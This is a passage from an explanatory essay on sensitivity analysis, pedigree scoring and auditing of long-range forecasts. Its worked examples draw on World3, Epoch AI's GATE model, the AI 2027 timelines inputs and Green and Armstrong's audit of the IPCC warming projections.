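The model *y = x1 · x2*, with two independent inputs, can be worked by hand. Suppose *x1* has a mean of 2 and a variance of 1, and *x2* has a mean of 3 and a variance of 4. The average of a squared input is its squared mean plus its variance, which gives 5 for *x1* and 13 for *x2*. The average of *y²* is therefore 5 × 13 = 65. Subtracting the squared mean of *y*, which is 36, leaves a total variance of 29.

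If *x1* is known, the average result is 3 · *x1*, which has a variance of 9 × 1 = 9. If *x2* is known, the average is 2 · *x2*, which has a variance of 4 × 4 = 16. These add up to 25, and the remaining variance of 4 comes from the interaction.

| Input | First-order index | Total index |
|---|---|---|
| *x1* | 9/29 = 0.31 | (9 + 4)/29 = 0.45 |
| *x2* | 16/29 = 0.55 | (16 + 4)/29 = 0.69 |

The interaction's share is 4/29, or 0.14. The total indices add up to 1.14 because each of them includes it.

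Now suppose both means are zero and the variances are unchanged. Starting from the central values, changing *x1* gives *x1* × 0 = 0, and changing *x2* also gives 0, so varying one input at a time shows no effect. Both first-order indices are also zero, because the positive and negative results average to zero. Yet *y* still has a variance of 4, all of it from the interaction, and both total indices are 1. An analyst should therefore use the total index to decide which inputs to drop and the first-order index to decide which to research first.

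Most models have no formula this simple, so analysts estimate the indices from thousands of random runs. When each run is slow, they can start with Morris's screening method, which needs fewer runs. It changes one input at a time and repeats this from many random starting points. With ten inputs and twenty starting points, this takes 220 runs. An input whose effect is large from every starting point matters by itself, while one whose effect varies greatly between starting points either interacts with other inputs or acts non-linearly.

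All these results depend on the ranges the analyst chose. If the variance of *x1* in the worked example is 4 instead of 1, its first-order index rises from 0.31 to 0.53 and that of *x2* falls from 0.55 to 0.24, so their order reverses even though the model is the same. *Global sensitivity analysis workflows and rankings* (2025) compared methods on three simulators and found that they mostly agreed about which inputs mattered, but the choice of ranges was particularly critical for every method. *Robustness of the Sobol' indices to distributional uncertainty* (2018) gives a way to measure how far the indices would shift if the assumed distributions were wrong.

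Variance-based analysis gives an input with no range an index of zero. The 10% rule in the original *AI 2027* model had no range, so the analysis would have attributed none of the variation in the model's results to it. The simple reading of the first-order index also fails when inputs move together, and Grubler and Nakicenovic had questioned the assumption that inputs are independent.

Which inputs count as driving variables depends on the conclusion being tested, so an input that accounts for a large share of the variance isn't necessarily one of them. Saltelli and colleagues recommend tying each analysis to the question the model is supposed to answer. The important inputs can differ even between dates in the same model, so *The Role of Bifurcations in Parameter Estimation* (2026) calculates sensitivity indices at a series of time points.

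### Searching for the combinations that matter

Someone planning around a forecast often wants to know under what conditions the plan would fail, which they can't learn from a list of indices. *Scenario discovery*, which Bryant and Lempert described in 2010, is a method for finding those conditions. The analyst runs the model hundreds or thousands of times across the ranges of the inputs, marks the runs that produce the outcome of interest, and uses an algorithm to search for a simple description of what those runs have in common.

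The algorithm they used starts with a box containing every run. It repeatedly cuts a thin slice off one side, choosing the cut that most increases the share of remaining runs that have the outcome, until the box is small. The analyst then chooses which of the successive boxes to use. Later boxes tend to have higher *density*, the share of runs in the box that have the outcome, but lower *coverage*, the share of all runs with the outcome that fall in the box. A good box also restricts only two or three inputs, because a condition involving many inputs is hard to plan around.

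Suppose, in an invented example, that electric cars fail to reach half of car sales by 2040 in 200 of a model's 1,000 runs. The search finds a box in which the growth factor is below 1.12 and more than 30% of buyers will never switch. The box contains 160 runs, and 144 of them fail, so its density is 90%. Those 144 are 72% of all the failures, which is its coverage. A grid operator can now watch for these two conditions, and knows that the other 56 failures occur outside the box.

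Bryant and Lempert's method also changes the old dispute about probabilities for scenarios, because nobody has to assign a probability to every input before the runs begin. Once the search has found the conditions under which a plan fails, experts can argue about how likely those conditions are. But the proportion of runs that fail isn't itself the probability of failure. If the analyst spreads 1,000 runs evenly over the input ranges and 200 fail, about a fifth of the possible combinations of inputs lead to failure, but some combinations may be far more likely than others.

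### How often published analyses fall short

Saltelli and colleagues reviewed how well researchers carry out sensitivity analysis. They took the twenty most-cited papers on the subject from each of 19 fields, published between 2012 and 2017, and kept 280 after removing duplicates and papers that didn't qualify. Researchers varied the inputs together in 41% of the papers and one at a time in 34%. In the other 25%, the method was unclear or there was no sensitivity analysis. About 7% of the papers used a clearly linear model, and 61% used a clearly nonlinear one.

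The review's summary gives the proportion of inadequate papers as 42%, while its conclusions give a range from just over 20% to 65%. The low end assumes that every model of unclear form is linear. The 34% figure is a direct count and the easiest to interpret. Saltelli helped develop the methods that the review recommends, so he had a stake in the result, but the argument against changing one input at a time in a non-linear model is mathematical and doesn't depend on who makes it. The sample covers highly cited research of all kinds, not long-range forecasts in particular.

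The review suggests several reasons for the poor practice. When modellers change one input at a time, the results are easy to explain, since any change must come from that input. Changing all the inputs at once is more likely to crash the model, though the reviewers consider this an advantage because it nearly always exposes bugs, much as the backcast exposed one in *AI 2027*. An honest analysis may also produce a range too wide to be useful to whoever paid for the model, which tempts modellers to narrow the inputs until the output looks precise enough. For contested policy models, the reviewers recommend *sensitivity auditing*, which examines the whole process of building the model.

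Even a perfect analysis of the inputs tests only the model it is run on. The conclusion may also depend on the curve the modeller chose or on a cause the modeller left out. This is called *structural sensitivity*, and testing for it requires a rival model, such as the one in the last row of the electric-car table. The longest argument about both kinds of sensitivity concerns two books from the early 1970s.

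### *World Dynamics* and *The Limits to Growth*

In *World Dynamics* (1971), the engineer Jay Forrester of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology described a computer model of the world in which population, capital, natural resources, pollution and food production affected one another through feedback loops. A team at the same institute built a larger successor, World3, for the Club of Rome, a group of business people and scientists. *The Limits to Growth* (Meadows et al., 1972) presented World3's results to the public.

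World3 covers the years 1900 to 2100. In the "standard run", which keeps the historical settings, industry and population grow until resources become scarce around the middle of the twenty-first century. Industry, food production and population then fall steeply. American Scientist's *Computation and the Human Predicament* describes a run with double the initial resources, in which industry grows for longer and its pollution brings about a collapse a few decades later. Meadows and colleagues also ran World3 with population held constant after 1975. Industrial capital kept growing exponentially, and industry still collapsed when resources ran out.

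These runs changed one thing at a time, and each still ended in collapse, though for a different reason. The modellers avoided collapse only by changing several things together. *Uncertainty analysis of the Limits to Growth model* (Heath, Stappenbelt and Ros, 2019) reports that the shape of the standard run persisted unless the modellers made drastic changes, such as both limiting families to two children and allowing industry to invest only enough to replace worn-out capital.

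Critics thought the collapse came from the assumptions. The economist William Nordhaus attacked Forrester's model in a 1973 review, *World dynamics: measurement without data*, and explained his objections in an interview for Oltmans's *On Growth* (1974). Forrester had assumed that population grows faster as people get richer, whereas nearly every empirical study had found the opposite. Nordhaus built a simplified version of the model and changed that assumption so that population stayed level or fell slightly, and the model then produced greater affluence than the world had ever seen.

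Holding population constant prevented disaster in Nordhaus's simplified model but not in World3. How much the population assumption matters depends on what else is in the model, so a finding about one model can't settle the question for another. In *The debate on World dynamics* (1974), Forrester, Low and Mass raised a related objection about the evidence, that Nordhaus had taken one relationship out of a system in which several affect population at once.

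Nordhaus's other main objections were to the model's treatment of technology and prices. Past studies had found that the output from a given quantity of labour, capital and materials had risen by 1.5% to 3% a year for a century, but Forrester's model included no such improvement. Nor did it include prices, which rise when something becomes scarce and encourage people to use less of it or find a substitute. The model assumed a starting stock of resources that would last 400 years at the current rate of use.

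A calculation much simpler than either model shows how much depends on this omission. If use grows by 3% a year, a supply that would last 400 years at the current rate of use lasts about 86, and doubling the supply adds only about 22 more. If people also get 2% more out of each tonne every year, so that use grows by only 1%, the original supply lasts about 161 years. If use shrinks by more than 0.25% a year, the supply never runs out. The size of the supply is uncertain and easy to argue about, but it matters less than the difference between how fast demand grows and how fast people get more out of each tonne.

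Cole and colleagues at the University of Sussex reached a similar result with the full models in *Thinking about the Future* (1973). Letting usable resources and pollution control improve by a percent or two each year postponed the collapse indefinitely. World3 already had a run with very rapid technological progress, but the technology in that run was expensive. Herrington (2022), in *The Limits to Growth model*, describes the outcome as a decline caused by rising technology costs, without a collapse. So the disagreement was partly about whether steady improvement can continue for a century at little cost, which concerns the structure of the model as well as a growth rate.

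### Three changes of 10%

In 1976, Vermeulen and de Jongh altered each input of World3 slightly to find which affected the results most, then changed several together. Heath and colleagues report that changing just three inputs by 10% each from 1975 onwards averted the population collapse. The changes increased the capital needed to produce a unit of industrial output and the share of that output that goes to consumption, and reduced the average lifetime of industrial capital.

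An example with rounded numbers shows how such small changes could do this. Suppose that industry puts 43% of its output into consumption and 36% into new capital, that it needs $3 of capital for every $1 of yearly output, and that capital lasts 14 years. New investment then adds 12% to the capital stock each year and wear removes about 7.1%, so the stock grows by 4.9%. After the three changes, investment adds 9.6% and wear removes 7.9%, so the stock grows by only 1.7%. Modest changes to investment and wear cut growth by about two-thirds because growth is the small difference between them.

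If the 10% stands for errors in measurement, the result is damaging, because nobody in 1972 knew these quantities to within 10%. If it stands for something society might choose, the result is closer to what the modellers had been saying, that slower industrial growth could prevent a collapse. The changes only partly fit this second reading, because a society could choose to consume more and invest less, but few would choose machines that wear out sooner.

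Heath and colleagues tested the first reading by running World3 a million times, drawing its inputs at random from ranges based on the original data. The results varied widely in size, with population in the middle 90% of runs spanning a range of 3.76 billion people by 2030. But more than 95% of the runs had nearly the same rise and fall. In a sample of 100 population paths, two rose slowly all the way to 2100.

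This is compatible with what Vermeulen and de Jongh found. They had shown that a narrow set of input values avoids the forecast outcome, and the million runs showed that random errors seldom produce those values. If three independent inputs each have a standard deviation of 10%, the chance that all three are off by at least 10% in the required directions is about 0.4%. The result of the million runs depends on treating the inputs as independent, and on ranges whose width Heath and colleagues call "essentially arbitrary" where data were scarce.

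Jochaud Du Plessix, Fenet and Longaretti (2021), in *Analysing the validity and robustness of the iconic World 3 global model*, also argue that Vermeulen and de Jongh reached incorrect conclusions because they assessed the inputs too generically. Yet the slides for the same project, Du Plessix's *Validity and robustness of system dynamics global models* (2021), list the same three capital inputs among the most influential, using Morris's screening and Sobol's indices. The early ranking has held up better than the inference that the collapse resulted only from the values chosen for a few inputs.

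None of the million runs tested World3's structure. The model has no separate renewable resources, which Heath and colleagues say makes some kind of collapse nearly guaranteed. It also treats energy and materials as one quantity. They think simplifications like these could cause larger errors than the inputs do. In 2012, Dale and colleagues built a rival model of the world's energy supply that included renewable sources, and total energy production still fell sharply after 2060. This is one model and it covers energy alone, so it shows only that adding renewables doesn't automatically remove the downturn.

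The modellers had a general answer to complaints about sensitivity. They wrote in the 1972 book that they were interested "only in the broad behavior modes" of the system (quoted in Turner 2008), such as whether growth levels off smoothly or overshoots and collapses. In *Groping in the dark* (1982), a book about the first decade of global modelling, Donella Meadows wrote that she had great confidence in World3's qualitative conclusions and relatively great confidence in its feedback loops, but she called some of the numbers "pure guesses" (passage reproduced by EncycloReader). This is a reasonable defence against critics who fault the model for getting a date wrong, but not against Nordhaus or Cole and colleagues, whose changes to the model altered its broad behaviour.

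### Comparisons with what happened

The argument remains unsettled after fifty years of data. In a widely reported 2021 study, Gaya Herrington compared four World3 scenarios with measurements of population, industrial output, food, pollution and other variables. *Dire Warning*, in Dartmouth Alumni Magazine, reports that two of the four tracked the data very closely, and links this to economic decline within a decade and possible collapse by 2040.

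The two best fits were the run with doubled resources and the run with rapid technological progress. According to Herrington's summary, the first ends in collapse from pollution and the second in a decline without collapse. The two paths had barely separated by about 2020, so measurements up to then fit both about equally well. A reader who hears that "*The Limits to Growth* was right" would therefore need to know which run the claim refers to.

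In Heath and colleagues' own comparison with the standard run, industrial output and food per person matched well, and population was about 11% higher than in the model. Far more non-renewable resources remained than the model implied. This difference matters most because resource depletion starts the decline in that run. They also note that an ordinary exponential curve would have fitted population and industrial output to date.

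*Recalibration of limits to growth* (Nebel et al., 2023) adjusted the inputs of World3 to fit recent data. Most variables peaked higher and a few years later, but the model still overshot and collapsed in the same decade as before. The inputs that changed most included the lifetime of industrial capital and the delay before pollution takes effect, both on Du Plessix's list of influential inputs. Recalibration fits the existing structure to the data as closely as possible, but it can't show whether a model with prices or renewable resources would have fit equally well and produced a different outcome.

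### GATE, a model with adjustable inputs

Readers in 1972 had to trust the modellers on most of this or reprogram the model themselves. *GATE* (Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues, 2025) describes Epoch AI's model of AI and the economy, which runs in a web browser. Readers can change its inputs, see the graphs update and compare several runs side by side. The paper lists a default and a permitted range for most inputs, usually with a reason for the choice.

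In GATE, investment in chips and research increases effective compute, which allows AI to do a larger share of the tasks that people now do. This automation raises output, some of which pays for more investment. The speed of automation depends mainly on how much effective compute full automation requires and how much less the first substantial automation requires, a gap similar to the one in Davidson's model. If the gap is narrow, AI takes over a large share of tasks soon after crossing a threshold.

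The economic effect of automation depends heavily on how easily plentiful work on some tasks can make up for scarce work on others. GATE represents this with a number, *ρ*, which ranges from −5 to −0.2 and has a default of −0.65. In an example from the paper, labour becomes unlimited on a third of tasks while people remain evenly spread over the rest. Output then grows by a factor of

*(share of tasks not automated)^(1/ρ)*

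which is 2.25 when *ρ* is −0.5. Applying the same formula to other values gives the following results.

| *ρ* | A third of tasks automated | Nine-tenths automated |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | 1.08 times | 1.6 times |
| −0.65 (default) | 1.9 times | 35 times |
| −0.2 | 7.6 times | 100,000 times |

These figures are upper bounds, because the full model limits the amount of AI labour, but they show a large interaction between the two inputs. Starting from the top left, raising the share of tasks to nine-tenths multiplies output by 1.6, and changing *ρ* to −0.2 multiplies it by 7.6. Changing both multiplies it by 100,000. Someone who tested each input separately, resetting one before changing the other, could conclude that neither had much effect.

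GATE's ready-made settings can also mislead because some bundles set the inputs to their 5th or 95th percentile values. If two inputs are independent and each has a 5% chance of being at or above its 95th percentile, the chance that both are is 0.25%, and it shrinks further with every independent input added. The output of such a bundle is therefore usually much more extreme than the 95th percentile of the results.

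With its default inputs, the model predicts very high growth and investment. empiricrafting's *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, the notes to a podcast about the paper, reports world economic growth of 23% in 2027. Epoch AI's *Announcing GATE* says that investment in computing could exceed 10% of world GDP, about fifty times its level at the time, but adds that Epoch AI was still working out how robust such findings were. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* puts the optimal investment in AI for 2025 at $25 trillion, compared with the $500 billion committed to OpenAI's Stargate project. The figure is so high because workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, and a system that could do all their work would justify a very large investment.

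Much of the growth follows from that investment, which in GATE is decided by a single imaginary planner, with no competing companies or cautious lenders. The planner invests whatever is best for consumers in the long run and, in the basic version, knows how much computation automation will take. The 23% therefore projects what could happen if the world invested as this planner would, which it did not do in 2025. Readers can't replace the planner with a market, but they can have the planner undervalue research or make it uncertain about automation, which Erdil and colleagues expect to reduce or delay investment.

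Erdil and colleagues acknowledge that varying the inputs cannot fully address limitations like this one. They also note that leaving out AI's contribution to research in other fields may make the growth figures too low, while leaving out shortages of training data may make automation come too early. Finding out how much the planner matters would require a version of the model in which rival companies decide what to invest, which the paper lists as future work.

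## Checking where the inputs come from

Sensitivity analysis shows which inputs a forecast depends on, but not whether their values are well founded. To judge that, a reader has to look at each input's *provenance*, meaning whether it came from measurement, another study, expert judgement or a guess.

Suppose two inputs each account for 40% of the variance in a forecast of electric-car sales. One is the yearly fall in battery prices, with a range taken from decades of records. The other is the share of drivers who will never go electric, which the forecaster guessed at 10% to 40%. The forecaster could just as easily have guessed 5% to 60%, and because the sensitivity ranking depends on the ranges, the ranking is also partly a guess.

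PBL, the Dutch government's environmental assessment agency, describes a chart that plots how much each input contributes to the spread in the results against how well supported that input is. A poorly supported input matters little if the result hardly depends on it. An influential, well-supported input also makes the forecast uncertain, but mostly because the world is unpredictable. The inputs to worry about are both influential and poorly supported, like the rate of algorithmic progress, which Cotra had researched least.

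### Pedigree scores

Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz proposed a system for recording a number's reliability and origin alongside the number itself. It is called NUSAP, after its five parts: numeral, unit, spread, assessment and pedigree. In "3 °C ± 50%", the numeral is 3, the unit is degrees Celsius and the spread is 50% either way. The assessment is an overall judgement of reliability, which can be a word such as "optimistic" or a grade from 0 to 1. The pedigree is a set of scores for how people arrived at the number.

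An estimate's spread is different from its reliability. *Assessing and Communicating Data Quality in Policy-Relevant Research* (Costanza, Funtowicz and Ravetz, 1992) compares the two to a marksman's precision and accuracy. If the gun's sight is faulty, the shots can land close together and still miss the bullseye. A forecaster can likewise give a narrow range around a number that nobody has good reason to believe. The paper's pedigree table, condensed here, has three columns.

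| Score | Theory | Data | Acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Established theory, many tests | Controlled experiments | All but cranks |
| 3 | Theoretical model, few tests | Historical or field data | All but rebels |
| 2 | Computer model with approximations | Calculated from indirect measurements | Competing schools |
| 1 | Simple correlations, no known cause | Educated guesses | Low, in a new field |
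| 0 | Bare assertion | Pure guesses | None |

Costanza and colleagues, for example, scored a 1980s forecast that the Earth would warm by 1.6 to 4.5 °C over forty years. They gave it 2 for theory, because climate scientists were relying on computer models that approximated the causes, and 2 for data, because the inputs were mostly calculated values. They also gave it 2 for acceptance, for a total of 6 out of 12, so they wrote the forecast as 3 °C ± 50% with a grade of 0.5.

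The right columns depend on the kind of number. PBL gives a table for emissions data with columns for how closely the measured quantity matches the one the analyst wants, how direct the evidence is, how rigorous the method was, and whether anyone has checked the result independently. These criteria also work for the inputs to the *AI 2027* timelines model. Here are plausible scores for two of those inputs.

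| Criterion | Starting horizon of 15 minutes | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|
| Match to the quantity wanted | 2: METR's tasks resemble a programmer's job but aren't the same | 0: nobody measured anything |
| Evidence | 3: small sample of direct measurements | 1: educated guess |
| Method | 2: acceptable, but experts disagree about its reliability | 0: no method described |
| Independent checks | 2: others have reanalysed METR's own data | 0: none before publication |
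| Total | 9 out of 16, or 0.56 | 1 out of 16, or 0.06 |

Another scorer might change any of these scores by a point, but that wouldn't close the gap. The 10% is the worse-supported input, and plausible changes to it move the central estimate of the wait far more than METR's measurement error does.

Since the scores are judgements, PBL suggests asking several experts and describes a way to plot their scores that shows where they disagree. The lowest score on each criterion marks the edge of a green area, the highest marks the edge of an amber area around it, and the rest is red. An average would hide the difference between a group that agrees on 2 and one that is split between 0 and 4.

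Costanza and colleagues also give rules for carrying grades through a calculation. When an analyst multiplies two numbers, the product gets the lower of their grades, so a forecast that multiplies the two inputs above would have a grade of 0.06. A sum gets the average of its parts' grades, weighted by the size of each part. Subtraction can be worse, because the relative error grows when the two numbers are close. If two quantities are 95 and 92, each give or take 1, their difference is 3 give or take 2, so an error of about 1% becomes one of about 67%. World3 had this problem because its industrial growth was a small difference between investment and wear. In such cases, the rules lower the grade by up to half. Costanza and colleagues admit that the details are somewhat arbitrary, and they warn against using the scores in elaborate mathematics as if they were measurements.

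In 2000 the Health Council of the Netherlands reported a fairly consistent association between childhood leukaemia and living near overhead power lines. The government then asked its public health institute how many cases the lines would cause if the association were causal. The institute calculated 0.4 to 0.5 extra cases a year, on top of about 110. *What do I make of your Latinorum?* (Saltelli, Guimarães Pereira and colleagues, 2012) describes how De Jong and colleagues later found 35 assumptions in the calculation, several of which the institute's report hadn't stated. A workshop that included the institute's own experts ranked the assumptions by their likely influence on the answer and scored their pedigree.

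The assumptions that mattered most had the lowest scores. At the top was the one the government had asked for, that power lines cause leukaemia at all. The most troublesome assumptions came with numbers the institute borrowed from other fields, such as the relative risks from pooled studies of patients, so someone who checked only the institute's own calculations would have missed them.

### Seven rules for auditing a model

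Scoring inputs one by one doesn't catch unwritten assumptions or a model built to answer the wrong question. The same 2012 paper, published in a journal in 2013, therefore proposed seven rules for *sensitivity auditing*, which cover how people use a model as well as how they build it. The "Latinorum" in its title refers to the Latin that educated people once used to confuse everyone else, and the paper argues that modellers sometimes use mathematics the same way. *Sensitivity auditing* (Lo Piano, Sheikholeslami and colleagues, 2023) explains the current version of the rules.

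| Rule | What an auditor asks |
|---|---|
| Check against a rhetorical use of mathematics | Is the model bigger than the question needs? Are people applying its results where they don't belong? |
| Hunt for assumptions | What does the model take for granted, including things its makers may have forgotten? |
| Detect garbage in, garbage out | Has anyone understated the uncertainty of the inputs to make the answer look firm, or overstated it to discredit the answer? |
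| Find sensitive assumptions before they find you | Did the modellers test their weak points before critics did? |
| Aim for transparency | Can an outsider inspect the model and follow how it works? |
| Do the right sums, not just the sums right | Is this the right question, and whose concerns does it leave out? |
| Perform thorough uncertainty and sensitivity analyses | Did the modellers vary all the doubtful inputs together? |

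The third rule covers both deliberately understating and deliberately overstating uncertainty. A company seeking approval for a project has a reason to make the costs look certain, while one trying to avoid regulation has a reason to make the harm from its products look uncertain. The fourth rule is partly advice to modellers. The economist Nicholas Stern added a sensitivity analysis to his estimate of the costs of climate change only after others had attacked the estimate, and Lo Piano and colleagues consider even that analysis weak.

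*Unpacking the modelling process via sensitivity auditing* (Lo Piano, Sheikholeslami and colleagues, 2022) applies the rules to six cases. One is a 2016 study of how better farming and changed diets could feed the world in 2050. It concluded that the world could manage with 438 million hectares less farmland. The three digits suggest accuracy to within about a million hectares, but estimates of current farmland are uncertain by about 1,000 million. The study gave no range, and its model was not openly available. The study also assumed that yields would keep rising, without allowing for diminishing returns.

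The comparison with today's uncertainty is a little unfair. If the current figure is too high, a 2050 figure calculated from it is probably too high as well, and much of the error will cancel in the difference between them. But the study would have had to show this, and even then 438 would be hard to defend without a range.

Under the sixth rule, Lo Piano and colleagues object that the study looked at hunger from the point of view of rich countries and treated it as a technical problem, leaving out unequal power in the international food trade. Correcting this framing might affect whether anyone should use the 438 to decide what to do about hunger, even if the number itself stayed the same.

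Another of the six cases concerns global models of irrigation water needs, which international bodies, including the World Bank and the IPCC, use to inform policy. These models have dozens of inputs and need a lot of computing power, yet a simple formula with one input, the area of irrigated land, comes close to reproducing their estimates of total withdrawals. The models also treat irrigation as a matter of engineering and biology, and leave out farmers' habits and know-how, which affect water use.

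Because a one-line formula can approximate the model, a reader interested in the global total should start with the forecast of irrigated area and where it came from. This doesn't prove the model wrong, and its detail may still help with a particular region or season. The auditors also have an interest here, since several of them wrote the earlier critiques on which the six cases draw, including the one that proposed the formula.

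### Assumptions logs

An audit is much easier when modellers have recorded their assumptions as they worked. The British government's guidance, Government Analysis Function's *The AQuA Book* (2025), revised from a 2015 edition, tells analysts to keep an *assumptions log* that describes each assumption, estimates its effect and reliability, and records who made it, when and why, and who signed it off. The manual also requires someone other than the analyst to check the work.

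The *Assumptions and decision log guide*, a draft template from another government team, Best Practice and Impact, adds more fields. Analysts give each assumption a value and a range where they can, a red, amber or green rating for quality, and a low, medium or high rating for sensitivity. The two ratings correspond to the axes of PBL's chart and fit on a spreadsheet. Analysts also set a date for the next review, because an assumption that was reasonable in 2023 may not be by 2026.

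Two of the fields would have helped with problems described earlier. One records the module and line of code where the assumption operates, so an important choice in a published program is less likely to go unnoticed. The other lists the assumptions that each assumption depends on. In the *AI 2027* model, an entry linking the starting horizon to the length of the first doubling would have shown users that the two should be changed together.

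Logs have an obvious weakness, which is that people can only write down the assumptions they notice.

### Assumption-based planning

RAND developed a method for finding unstated assumptions, mainly for the US Army, which has to plan decades ahead. According to RAND's *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002), organisations can often trace an unwelcome surprise to an assumption that their leaders hadn't expected to fail or had forgotten they were making. The method starts from a plan instead of a model, so it also works on a forecast written entirely in prose.

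Dewar's book divides the work into five steps. Planners first list the assumptions in the plan. They then pick out those that are *load-bearing*, meaning the plan would have to change if they failed, and *vulnerable*, meaning a plausible event could make them fail within the period the plan covers. For each of these they choose *signposts*, observable events that would show the assumption is failing. They also look for *shaping actions*, which make the assumption more likely to hold, and *hedging actions*, which prepare for it to fail.

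A grid operator's plan for new power lines might rely on electric cars reaching half of new car sales by 2035. The growth factor behind that date is load-bearing, because if growth is slower, the operator will have built too much too soon. It is vulnerable if a new government might end subsidies for buyers. A good signpost is the share of sales in 2028, which should be about 27.5% if growth is on course. The operator could shape events by making it easier to connect public chargers, and hedge by signing construction contracts that let it delay the second half of the work.

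A load-bearing assumption is close to what earlier sections called a driving variable. It counts as vulnerable if there is a plausible way for it to fail, and planners don't need to estimate the probability. They can therefore use this test even when they can't agree on numbers, but planners with different ideas of what is plausible will list different assumptions as vulnerable.

A signpost has to be specific enough that the operator can tell whether it has been met. An operator can act on "reconsider if the 2028 share is below 26%" but not on "watch battery prices." The date also matters, because a warning is of little use after the operator has poured the concrete.

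### What an auditor may vouch for

ISAE 3400, the international standard for accountants who examine predictions about a company's finances, separates forecasts from projections much as the first section did. A *forecast* rests on best-estimate assumptions about the events managers expect and the actions they expect to take. A *projection* rests at least partly on hypothetical assumptions about things that may not happen. For example, a retailer makes a forecast when it estimates the profits it expects next year, and a projection when it estimates what it would earn if it opened forty shops abroad, which it hasn't decided to do.

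Best-estimate assumptions need supporting evidence. A hypothetical assumption doesn't need evidence that it will come true, but the auditor has to be satisfied that it suits the purpose of the projection and isn't clearly unrealistic. The auditor also considers whether managers have followed its consequences through, a step often missing from stories about technology. If a company assumes that it will sell more than its factory can make, for example, the projection has to include the cost of a bigger factory or of paying someone else to make the goods.

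In their report, auditors can give an opinion on whether the company prepared the figures properly from its assumptions. They make a weaker statement about the assumptions themselves, which is that nothing has come to their attention that makes them believe the assumptions are an unreasonable basis for the prediction. They are not allowed to vouch for the predicted result, and they must warn readers that the actual result is likely to differ from it, perhaps by a lot. In terms of *y = f(x; s)*, the opinion covers the calculation *f*, the weaker statement covers the inputs *x* and the structure *s*, and neither gives assurance about the outcome *y*.

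### An audit of the IPCC's warming projections

In *Global Warming*, the best-known attempt to audit a long-range forecast, Green and Armstrong (2007) examined the temperature projections in that year's IPCC report and made a much bolder claim. Both were specialists in forecasting methods, and Armstrong had led a project that condensed forecasting research into principles. By then there were 140, including "Keep forecasting methods simple" and "Be conservative in situations of high uncertainty or instability".

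Green and Armstrong asked 240 experts, most of them IPCC authors or reviewers, for the most credible source of long-range temperature forecasts. Of the 42 who named one, 30 named the IPCC's report. Green and Armstrong then separately rated the methods in its chapter on climate models against each forecasting principle, from −2 for a failure to +2 for full compliance. Their average ratings were −1.37 and −1.35.

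They judged 127 of the principles relevant and found enough information to rate 89. The chapter violated 72 of these, 60 of them clearly. They concluded that the projections were scientists' opinions expressed in mathematics, and that claims of future warming "have no more credence than saying that it will get colder". For policy, they recommended a forecast of no change because, they explained, nobody had shown how to do better, not because they believed the climate would stay the same.

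Some of their complaints were reasonable. They could find nothing on forecasting methods among the chapter's 788 references. They also answered the defence that the IPCC publishes projections, not forecasts. The chapter used "forecast" and related words 37 times and "predict" and related words 90 times, and the experts they surveyed plainly treated the results as forecasts.

RealClimate, a blog run by climate scientists, replied with a parody that scored Green and Armstrong on six "principles of cross-disciplinary acceptance", such as talking to people in the field. It gave them an overall score of −1.66, though the six scores average −1.33. The parody also included serious objections. Green and Armstrong had marked the models down for not being tested on data that wasn't used to build them. RealClimate answered that modellers adjust their models mainly to match the present-day climate, not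 the history of temperature changes, so past changes are a real test. Modellers had tested the models on the last ice age, for instance. They had also predicted the effects of the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo before they happened, and the IPCC's projections had already done better than a forecast of no change.

The IPCC's projections continued to do better than a forecast of no change. In NASA's temperature record, each year from 2015 to 2024 was warmer than every year before 2015, and the decade averaged about 0.4 °C warmer than the ten years up to 2007. The no-change forecast missed all of that warming. The IPCC had projected about 0.2 °C a decade, or a little over 0.3 °C for the same interval.

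### Why the checklist failed

Green and Armstrong treated the temperature record much as they would a sales record. They cited research in which a forecast of no change beat a forecast based on the trend in companies' annual sales. Forecasting no change makes sense when past figures are the main guide and nobody knows what drives them. But climate scientists expected warming because of a known cause, not because temperatures had been rising. Physicists had known since the nineteenth century that carbon dioxide traps heat, and people were adding more of it every year.

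Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air reduces the heat escaping to space by about 3.7 watts per square metre, and the planet then warms until it gives off that much more. Each degree of warming increases the heat given off by about 3.2 watts per square metre, so the warming comes to 3.7 / 3.2, or a little over 1 °C, if nothing else changes. Other things do change, especially clouds, and scientists in 2007 disagreed about how much warming these changes would add. For cooling to be as likely as warming, though, something would have to cancel the whole effect. Green and Armstrong collected many admissions of uncertainty from the IPCC's chapter, but these were mostly about the amount of warming and give little reason to doubt its direction.

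Green and Armstrong's principles also assume that forecasting gets harder the further ahead one looks, but the direction of climate change is easier to forecast over longer periods. Temperatures vary from one year to the next by one or two tenths of a degree, which is enough to hide a year's warming but not thirty years' worth. Green and Armstrong cited poor forecasts of the next season's weather and of El Niño, a Pacific warming that comes and goes every few years, but neither is good evidence about the effect of a steady warming influence.

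The audit might have revealed this, since some of the 140 principles concern theory. One is to use theory and expert knowledge to decide the direction of a relationship, and another is to match the model to the underlying phenomena. But Green and Armstrong left 38 relevant principles unrated for lack of information, including these two. The score therefore excluded the principles on which a physics-based model had its best chance of doing well.

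The total of 72 violations is also less damning than it looks, because the principles overlap. The list of clear violations has separate entries for comparing the track records of different methods, examining the value of alternative methods, comparing reasonable methods, and comparing the forecasts they produce. A forecaster who doesn't compare methods can violate all four. Green and Armstrong report strong empirical support for only 31 of the 140 principles. They were also the only raters, and both had helped develop the checklist. They invited others to repeat the exercise, but nobody had done so by the time they published.

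Even a fair score couldn't have supported their conclusion, because ignoring good procedure removes only one reason to trust a forecast. Here the physics was another. A pedigree table at least has a column for theory, and scorers can apply it to each claim separately. In 1992, Costanza and colleagues gave the *size* of the warming 2 out of 4 for theory. The more modest claim that adding carbon dioxide warms the planet would have deserved a higher score even then.

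Most technology forecasts depend on inputs that no law of physics determines, such as how quickly AI time horizons double or how many drivers will refuse to go electric. For these inputs, Green and Armstrong's advice to compare a complicated model with a simple one is still worth following.

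## Separating wrong inputs from a wrong model once events are known

Green and Armstrong audited the IPCC's warming projections mainly by examining how climate scientists had made them. Someone auditing an older forecast can also compare it with what happened. The size of the error is not very informative by itself, because wrong inputs and a wrong model can produce equally large errors.

To tell these apart, an auditor reruns the old model with the inputs that actually occurred. Error that disappears came from the inputs, and error that remains came from the model:

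*f(guessed inputs) − outcome = [f(guessed inputs) − f(actual inputs)] + [f(actual inputs) − outcome]*

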